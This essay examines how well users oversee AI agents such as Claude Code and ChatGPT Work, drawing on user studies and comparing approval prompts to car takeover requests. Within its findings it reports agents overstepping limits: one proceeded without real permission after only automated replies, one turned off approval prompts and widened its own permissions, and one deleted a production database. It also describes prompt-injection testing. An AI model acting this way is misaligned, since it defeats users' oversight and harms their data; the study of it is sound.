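
The proposal was designed for Levels 4 and 5, but it would also suit the minimum risk manoeuvre of a Level 3 car. Engineers can inject faults into a simulated car thousands of times, so it is feasible to obtain the 2,995 successes needed for a 99.9% claim. They would still have to choose situations that represent real roads, because an unrepresentative sample of situations is just as misleading as an unrepresentative sample of people.

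### Medical devices for lay users

Manufacturers of medical devices face a similar problem, since patients use equipment such as insulin pumps and injectors at home. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends a final validation test with at least 15 participants from each group of users. If both nurses and patients will use a pump, the company should test at least 15 of each, and success among the nurses can't make up for failures among the patients.

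The guidance also advises against using the manufacturer's own employees as test participants, except in special cases. Participants should receive only the training that real users would get, with a delay before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. This makes the test more demanding than one in which people practise takeovers just beforehand.

Fifteen successes out of 15 are only enough evidence to claim a success rate of at least about 82%. But the agency is less interested in estimating that rate than in having the company investigate why each serious mistake happened and whether a better design could prevent it. A carmaker could do the same when one of its 20 participants fails, instead of only counting the failure.

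Device testing is easier than car testing in one respect, because patients usually choose when to begin an injection, and a company can reproduce that situation reasonably well in a room. It is much harder to recreate the moment when a car interrupts someone after months of uneventful driving.

Testing each group separately would still be useful for cars. Suppose that drivers over 75 make up 10% of customers and that half of them can't handle a particular takeover, while everyone else can. Everyone in a random sample of 20 customers would succeed 36% of the time. If the company instead tested 20 drivers over 75, the chance of all of them succeeding would be about one in a million.

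## What do AI agent products expect their users to catch?

Makers of AI agents give their users a list of jobs, but they spread it over help pages, settings menus and approval prompts. For some of these jobs users have to keep watching, like the driver of a Level 2 car, and for others they wait for a signal, like the driver of a Level 3 car. By comparison, a company that makes an insulin pump has to list what patients must do with it before testing it on them.

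### The user's jobs

The user's most common job is to approve single actions. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, has a similar mode in which the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny" before each action. Work, an agent from the French company Mistral AI, asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. In *Safety and approvals*, the company assures users that nothing important happens in a connected tool without their approval.

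OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, which carries out multi-step tasks, can use a browser on a remote computer. According to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it prompts the user by default before visiting a new website. It also prompts the user before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a payment.

Users can also approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes, but it normally can't edit anything until the user accepts the plan. The user can then approve each edit separately or switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead. Approving a plan takes one decision rather than dozens, but the user has to foresee what could go wrong. Users can also accept a plan by accident, because the shortcut that usually switches between modes, Shift+Tab, accepts the plan while the approval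 question is on the screen.

OpenAI also used to require some users to watch its agent work. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "watch mode" in ChatGPT agent, the predecessor of ChatGPT Work. When the agent was logged into something sensitive, such as an email or bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Like the camera in a Level 2 car, watch mode could detect that a user had left, but not that they had stopped following what the agent was doing.

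ChatGPT Work is closer to Level 3. It replaced ChatGPT agent in July 2026, according to Spur, a company that sells customer-service chatbots. At launch, its cloud browser worked only on public pages and stopped if a website required a login. It can now use sites where the user has signed in, and it keeps working after the user switches off their phone. It pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation, which serves as a takeover request.

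In September 2026, OpenAI also began releasing "dots", which are always-on agents. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can monitor ongoing work and complete next steps in connected apps while its user does something else.

Users can take over the cloud browser to log in, finish a step that the agent can't complete, or rescue a stuck task. They type their passwords into a form whose contents the agent's model can't see. Another model checks the form for signs of phishing, but OpenAI also tells users to check the web address and the form's preview.

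OpenAI also expects users to stop the agent if it opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information. They can only do this if they are watching the agent, and the product is meant to make watching unnecessary. The user's last job is to check the result and its sources before relying on it.

Users also decide how much of this work to do. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". Some of ChatGPT's approval prompts include an "Always allow" option, and some of Claude Code's let the user approve a command and switch to auto mode at the same time. Someone tired of prompts can therefore prevent most future ones with the click that answers the current one. In recent versions, Claude Code's interactive sessions start in auto mode by default, so users who want to approve each action have to know they can switch to Manual.

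### What the makers tell users

Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells users not to treat it as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. OpenAI says its safeguards don't eliminate every risk, so users should review sensitive steps and important results. Mistral AI calls its approach "delegation with supervision", in which the user follows the agent's progress in real time.

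This is sensible advice, but users can follow it only if they know which operations are sensitive. A programmer may recognise that a database command is risky, but someone who has never learned to program is unlikely to. Like a Level 3 label, the instructions give users a role without evidence that they can perform it.

Some instructions have also become less specific. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* included a confirmation checklist that told users to check the website and recipient, the item or date, any price or account change, and the action itself. The current version has no such checklist, although the agent can now log in to accounts and OpenAI gives payments as an example of an action that needs confirmation.

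### Booking a flight

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT Work to book a flight to a wedding. The table shows what the user has to do at each stage, with an invented example of what could go wrong.

| Stage | The user's job | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Request | State the dates, budget and other constraints | The user forgets to mention a suitcase |
| Website access | Decide whether to allow the site | A little-known reseller looks like the airline |
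| Search | None, unless the user chooses to watch | The agent overlooks a better flight |
| Login | Check the address and form, then sign in | The page imitates the real one |
| Booking | Check the details and confirm | The flight lands after the ceremony |
| Result | Check the booking | The ticket has the wrong name |

The agent makes most of its choices during the search, the only stage designed to run without the user. The confirmation prompt then shows a single flight. The user can check its date and price, but can't tell from the prompt whether the agent rejected or missed a better option.

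*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web-browsing agent that lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions. The paper concludes that users also need to know which sources the agent didn't investigate, what information it looked for but didn't find, and what choices it made that seemed too minor to justify an interruption.

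However, the end user is the best person to check whether this booking fits their plans. A professional tester could confirm that the agent followed the request, but only the user knows that the wedding starts at noon. The comparison with cars can obscure this advantage that end users have over trained evaluators in personal tasks.

Clearing an inbox takes fewer decisions, but each one covers more. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* shows the agent sorting 12 fictional emails into newsletters, promotions and product updates that the user might want to unsubscribe from. After one simulated approval, the agent confirms that it has unsubscribed. A real user would have to check all 12 at once. If they overlooked a newsletter they wanted, the error would go unnoticed until they realized the newsletter had stopped coming.

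### Who took part in the tests?

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent asked users for confirmation when it should. The agent asked before 91.0% of relevant actions (the main measure, called confirmation recall), which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Among critical actions, it asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

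OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports what the agent did in tests. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software and gave them ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model must get the user's approval and is on by default for users.

| Share of tests with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
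|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

These rates are much higher than users should expect in everyday work, because OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes. The policy more than halved the older model's rate of unintended outcomes but made little difference to the newer model, which already made far fewer mistakes. The results cover only the agent's behaviour, not how often a person would have answered its requests correctly.

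OpenAI tested dots for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or email. Another AI model wrote the attacks, and 16,600 of the 50,000 simulated emails that dots received were malicious. None of the attacks succeeded. In the cases OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back, and notified or asked the user. That counts as a success for the agent, but in real use the user would then have to decide what to do about a convincing email that seems to come from a colleague.

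People took part in other tests of dots, but mainly as attackers. OpenAI describes them as highly technical and "deeply familiar with our models and systems". They impersonated coworkers and tried to steal synthetic data. OpenAI revised its confirmation policies after their findings and retested some of the scenarios. Such tests can show when an agent should ask for help, but not how well an ordinary customer would spot the deception, because the participants were experts at deceiving agents.

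Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of auto mode on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so, like the Google test drivers' reports, they leave out any error that nobody noticed.

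Anthropic, by contrast, ran all the safety evaluations of its browser agent in an autonomous mode, according to *From Piloting Claude for Chrome*, ziyunli's notes on the announcement of the pilot. Good results therefore don't depend on an attentive user, but they also provide no evidence about users.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people checking an agent. The 12 participants in their first study worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents, though none had used Magentic-UI before. They still missed small errors that mattered. Because they knew more about agents than most customers do, they may have done better than a company should expect of the general public.

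### Why isn't it enough for the agent to ask?

A carmaker that proved its car always sounds the chime on time wouldn't have shown that drivers take over safely. The same applies to agents. Let r be the share of wrong actions about which an agent asks the user, and h the share of those requests that the user refuses. Then

share of wrong actions stopped by the user = r × h.

Suppose an agent is about to make 1,000 wrong purchases and asks the user to approve 91% of them. Users who refuse 90% of the wrong purchases they see would stop 819, while users who refuse only 30% would stop 273. If the agent asked every time, the second group would still stop only 300.

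Confirmation recall doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. But Anthropic says frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its prompts.

A 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 7% of the requests were wrong and users refused exactly those, they would also accept 93%. To tell careful users from careless ones, researchers need to know which requests were wrong. As agents improve and wrong requests become rarer, users could miss a larger share of them because of the prevalence effect.

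An agent that asks for permission also has to wait for the answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the model worked on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges. The model tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A test that counted only requests for permission would have missed these cases. The scenario was extreme, however, and the model may have realised that it was a simulation.

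An agent can also remove the approval prompts. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, one task was to set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests. Without asking, the model gave the helper broader permissions than it needed and turned off approval for individual actions. Serious cases like this were rare, with 34 flags in about 54,000 tasks.

### Can a language model play the user?

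Testing agents on real people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the user, which lets them repeat the same conversation thousands of times. Whether the results apply to people depends on what the test is for.

Collaborative Gym, a test of people and agents working together, offers some direct evidence. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' summary of its results, collaboration improved performance with both simulated and real users. Communication problems meant that tasks took more steps with simulated users, and communication errors occurred in 65% of cases with real users. The simulated results correctly indicated that collaboration would help, so the simulation is useful for comparing designs.

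Simulated users are less suited to testing whether people catch an agent's mistakes. A simulated user presumably reads every prompt in full, without getting distracted or tired of answering as a real user might. Researchers could instruct the model to be careless, but they would first need to know how careless real people are, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

It would help to check directly whether simulated users refuse the same requests as real people do. OpenAI made a similar comparison for another part of its simulations, where a language model generated the responses of software tools. It showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

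Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that many safety tests fix the user's role and then check whether the model behaved safely. The tests don't vary what the user knew, when the user could have stopped the agent, or whether anyone could undo the result. In one of the 695 incidents analysed in the paper, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database, and the founder found out only afterwards. The same model could have been less dangerous in a product that required approval for that command, so testing the model alone can't establish how safe the product is.

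### The case for staged release

The makers of AI agents often release a product to a limited group, restrict what it can do, and relax the restrictions as they learn more. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that a pilot allowed the company to test its browser agent while improving the defences against prompt injection. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with its memory switched off and its network access restricted, and said it might revisit both decisions.

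The best argument for this approach is that some problems, such as complacency, appear only after long use. Anthropic developed auto mode after seeing that users accepted nearly every prompt and that some had switched the prompts off. It acknowledges that auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of the 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent without checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review each action. Without evidence from real use, the company might have overestimated how many users review carefully and designed the product for them.

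But early users of a product may differ from later ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature as a research preview for Team plan customers, with business and developer accounts to follow within days. It recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. OpenAI is releasing dots first to its Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans. These early customers probably have more experience with agents than the average user, and some have an administrator who can restrict what the agent does.

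A company also learns more from a staged release about the errors users report than about the ones they miss. Public records don't fill this gap. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that incident reports are rarely consistent in recording whether an agent needed approval or was running in the background, so outsiders often can't tell whether the user had a chance to stop the agent.

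## How often do users notice an agent's errors?

Incident reports leave out errors that nobody noticed, so most researchers who want to measure how often people catch errors plant the errors themselves. In the main experiments, people using ordinary displays caught between about one in seven and one in two of the errors. They did worst when checking was a small part of a job they were trying to finish.

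### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

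The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. With so many people, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

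The testers were weaker reviewers than auto mode and rarely caught what it missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a tester to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The later group may include more people who approve everything quickly, since they may get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the timing at random. If the decline is real, it suggests inattention more than ignorance, since testers wouldn't forget within one session what a dangerous command looks like.

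The 13.6% may not apply directly to customers. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, while a customer who sees a command that would delete their own database has a strong reason to stop it. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

Customers also know what they asked for. Anthropic examined real dangerous actions that auto mode had allowed and found that the check had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) knows whether that included overwriting the project's history. Testers working on an assigned task in an artificial project have less of this knowledge, so the experiment gave them little chance to use their main advantage over the automated check.

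Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless prompts the testers refused, which would help show whether they were reading the prompts at all. An independent replication with people working on their own projects would be valuable.

The testers fell between ordinary users and trained evaluators. A company had selected and paid them, as it would trained evaluators, but nobody had told them to watch for dangerous commands.

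### What do approval rates show?

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic says most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve them without reading.

But this figure, like the earlier 93%, could also come from careful users who see few bad requests. The agent may also have started to propose fewer bad actions, so the rise does not show that users have become less careful.

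By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are clearly willing to refuse. But plans are easier to read than commands, and users see far fewer of them. Users may also reject a sound plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors either.

Reviewing a plan carefully may make people less careful later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer who thinks this way has little reason to read the commands the agent runs after the plan is approved.

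The 97% also excludes people who have stopped seeing prompts. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

Users' own accounts suggest that many approvals are automatic. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

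A company also cannot assume that developers who review an agent's code carefully will approve its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

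Some permission prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to spot an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. The user would have to open and understand the file to make an informed decision.

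Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, judging how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rates in ordinary use are presumably much lower, since these sessions had been flagged as suspicious. Users also choose their mode, and they may well choose manual approval for riskier work, such as changing a live database. That could produce some of the difference even if people reviewed well.

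### When reviewing is the whole task

People notice more of an agent's errors when they have no other task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media to each approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions.

Many of the violations were hard to spot from the last step alone. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with the raw invoice data.

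Participants who saw an ordinary approval prompt caught 45% of the unsafe actions, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different commands and different people. The participants who caught 45% had no other task, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so the prevalence effect is very unlikely to explain why they missed the rest. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

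Participants caught more of the unsafe actions, 75.8%, with a display that put the user's original instruction, the history of the file and the combined effect of the action on one screen. They also refused more harmless actions, 14.2% compared with 8.3% with the ordinary prompt. Signal detection measures calculated from each group's pooled answers show that participants with the fuller display were both better at telling good requests from bad ones and readier to refuse. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 with the ordinary prompt, and the criterion (c) was 0.19, compared with 0.75.

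They also took twice as long to decide, with a median of 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3. At 100 prompts a day, that would be 55 minutes of reviewing instead of 27. Paid reviewers might accept this, but a customer who bought an agent to save time probably wouldn't put up with it for long.

### Errors that pass the tests

Users see an approval prompt when there is something to decide, but with a silent error they have to realise by themselves that the finished work needs a closer look. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a controlled experiment on this problem. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that caused the supplied tests to fail, and in two it made a silent error that the tests didn't detect. The introduction had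 warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A participant could discover this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero, but not by repeating the supplied example.

Participants resolved the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They simply accepted the code in only a few of the other 43.

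| How far participants got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two errors without a targeted check of this kind. The largest drop came between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as running the example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, the participant didn't recognise evidence of the error that was on the screen. Many of these people would have seemed diligent if a product had measured oversight by counting clicks or test runs.

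Participants usually didn't realize they had failed. Of the 43 confidence ratings they gave after tasks where they left the silent error unresolved, 34 (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had succeeded. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although part of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

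The 39% figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that the code for a class timetable merged back-to-back classes into one. The participants also had little at stake, and one said these tasks didn't seem to deserve much effort. In real work, people might check more carefully, but the programs would be much larger and nobody would warn them that the tests were incomplete.

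A visible failure may make users more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If one success is enough to restore complacency, occasional visible errors won't keep users alert. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants did about as well on silent errors after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%), so this finding needs a larger experiment.

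The errors that are hardest to notice may also be the most serious. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 experienced users rated kinds of agent failure, and the ones they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Nobody tested whether these beliefs were right.

### Checking an agent's work on the web

Many agents show a record of their steps so that users can check them, and this record often contains enough information to expose a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through, so a user who looked only at the last few steps would have missed where it began.

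Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people can use these records. They ran three studies of the web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 technology workers.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. Participants did much better with adding a pizza to an online shopping cart, a task whose result was easy to see. Only one of nine attempts went wrong.

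The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They identified only 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they would have followed a similar process. A sensible series of steps can still contain an error such as a wrong price, which a flowchart shows less clearly than the steps themselves.

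For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each interface. That small improvement therefore came from participants no longer rejecting the two correct answers that they had rejected with the old interface. With the new one, they found errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

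The new interface made people faster and more confident, but they missed as many errors as before. This is worrying for a product designer, because customers would probably like the interface, and neither they nor the company would easily notice that error detection hadn't improved. However, with 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate improvement.

### Everyday tasks and private information

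Most customers are not programmers or technology workers, and someone whose agent answers their messages does not typically deal with coding errors. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) studied a task that needs no technical skill. They recruited 300 American adults from an online panel and gave each an everyday scenario, such as answering their mother's question about work or helping a friend with a job opportunity.

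Each participant first wrote their own message and then read one drafted by an AI agent. The agent's draft always revealed something sensitive. The reply to the mother contained confidential company information, and the message to the friend mentioned another candidate's traumatic experience. Participants said which draft they preferred, or that both were good. The researchers pointed out the sensitive details only after that, and then asked how harmful it would be to share them.

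Nearly half of the participants (48%) preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. By the participants' own later judgements, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the messages they wrote themselves. It would have risen to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent it too. Just over a quarter of participants chose their own, less revealing draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. Others chose their own draft for different reasons, such as disliking the agent's tone, and so avoided the leak by luck.

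Even users who know their own preferences better than anyone else may fail to apply that knowledge. The participants compared the drafts as pieces of writing, even though they had just written a more discreet message themselves and cared about these details once someone pointed them out.

The setting makes the result somewhat pessimistic. The information was invented, participants had to choose between whole drafts when a real user could delete one sentence, and the researchers selected scenarios in which the agent's message leaked. Newer models may also leak less than those of 2024. But a real user wouldn't normally write their own version first, and might be even less likely to notice what the agent had added.

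Other research on everyday tasks suggests people notice some problems much more easily than others. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users stepped in when an agent got stuck, repeated itself, or ignored a clear limit such as shoes under $100. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), users missed an error in two hotel bookings and three cooking-game trials. Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as an error, since the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. Some users also saw the agent continue after a mistake and assumed it would correct itself later.

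Overseeing an agent can also help users. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks on manipulative websites on their own and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an earlier web agent, doing eight others. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

Telling people that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough for them to notice those mistakes. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites an experiment by Virk and Liu in which people who couldn't program often missed critical flaws in AI-generated data analyses, despite an explicit warning.

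### Do skilled or experienced users catch more?

Skill in the task seems to help users catch errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. But the trend is plausible, since someone who can't read the code has fewer ways to find out what is wrong with it.

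Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI were not detectably more thorough or more successful than those who rarely did. This matters when companies release a product first to experienced users and hope that later customers will learn with practice. People learn how to get work out of an agent by using it, but they can't learn from errors they never discover.

Experience may make people less critical. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research that followed reviewers over time and linked repeated exposure to agents' code changes with more approvals and fewer comments. The reviewers may have become complacent, or they may have been responding reasonably to better code.

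*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing experts and novices on the same agent task. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The researchers classed eight as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on a questionnaire.

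The task's data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without intervention, the agent built this substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. The model therefore appeared to be over 90% accurate, but only because its inputs already contained the answer. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

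Only two of the eight experts, and none of the novices, recognised that their model was circular. When the researchers asked participants about their own work, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. But three experts scored zero, including one who had handed everything to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Expertise let people understand the agent's work, but they still had to spend time on it.

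That time reduced how much participants finished. Those who understood their work well had completed 30% of the required output on average, compared with 76% for the rest. A manager who looked only at output would have preferred the participants who understood less.

Experts can also notice an error and do nothing about it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who were reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% in cases where the AI was right. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent deceived them, and that experts did worse than others in some scenarios.

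### The missing test of training

No published experiment appears to have given trained overseers and ordinary users the same agent task. The experts in the study by Ma and colleagues knew more about data science, but nobody had trained them to oversee an agent. The employees who tested Magentic-UI were familiar with agents and saw a demonstration of the product, but that is different from practising finding its errors. Anthropic's testers did this kind of work for pay, but they had no comparison group of ordinary customers.

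Results from separate experiments don't show which group is better at oversight when the conditions differ. Technology workers caught 54% of a web agent's wrong answers, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the technology workers knew that their task was to judge each answer, half of the answers were wrong, and they had about five minutes for each. The same people might approve a dangerous command as readily as Anthropic's testers did if they were trying to finish some code.

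Programmers, data scientists and technology workers in these samples all missed many errors, so technical knowledge doesn't guarantee good oversight. The researchers recruited people with different backgrounds and didn't randomly assign some of them to receive training, so these results don't rule out that training helps.

One result hints that training could help. Dissanayake and colleagues divided their six tasks into two rounds and, between rounds, showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent errors that participants resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised far more of the errors. One participant said learning about a failure had made them suspect a trap in the tasks.

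Part of that improvement may have come from practice with the interface, since every group received the feedback. The second round took place the same day, in a laboratory where a third of the tasks contained a silent error. To test whether such training helps customers, a company could give a few exercises with planted errors to some new users, chosen at random, and then plant harmless errors in their ordinary work months later. It would have to tell users about the planted errors and ask for their consent, which might make them check more carefully for a while.

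## How does taking over from an AI agent differ from taking over a car?

Researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking back control, but there are few experiments on people who oversee agents, and most are small. Some of the driving evidence also applies to agent users, who share drivers' problems with inattention, complacency and missing rare failures. Takeover times are much less useful because an agent, unlike a car at 130 km/h, can usually wait for its user to respond. How far the driving evidence applies therefore depends on which of the six assumptions about the overseer is in question.

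### Attention

Drivers look away when automation lets them, and people do the same with agents. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular agent users at a large technology company. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to other work during a run, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

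Part of the difficulty is that users can't tell how long they will have to wait. One interviewee said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In those sessions, Claude Code typically worked for about 20 seconds at a time, but one stretch in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or longer.

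A Level 3 driver who looks away is still in the driver's seat, and UN Regulation 157 requires the car to check this. An agent's user may be asleep or in a meeting. Even a user at their desk can miss the signal. One of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed missed it "all the time" despite watching for the end of a run. The driving evidence on attention therefore applies to agents too, and the problem is probably worse with agents.

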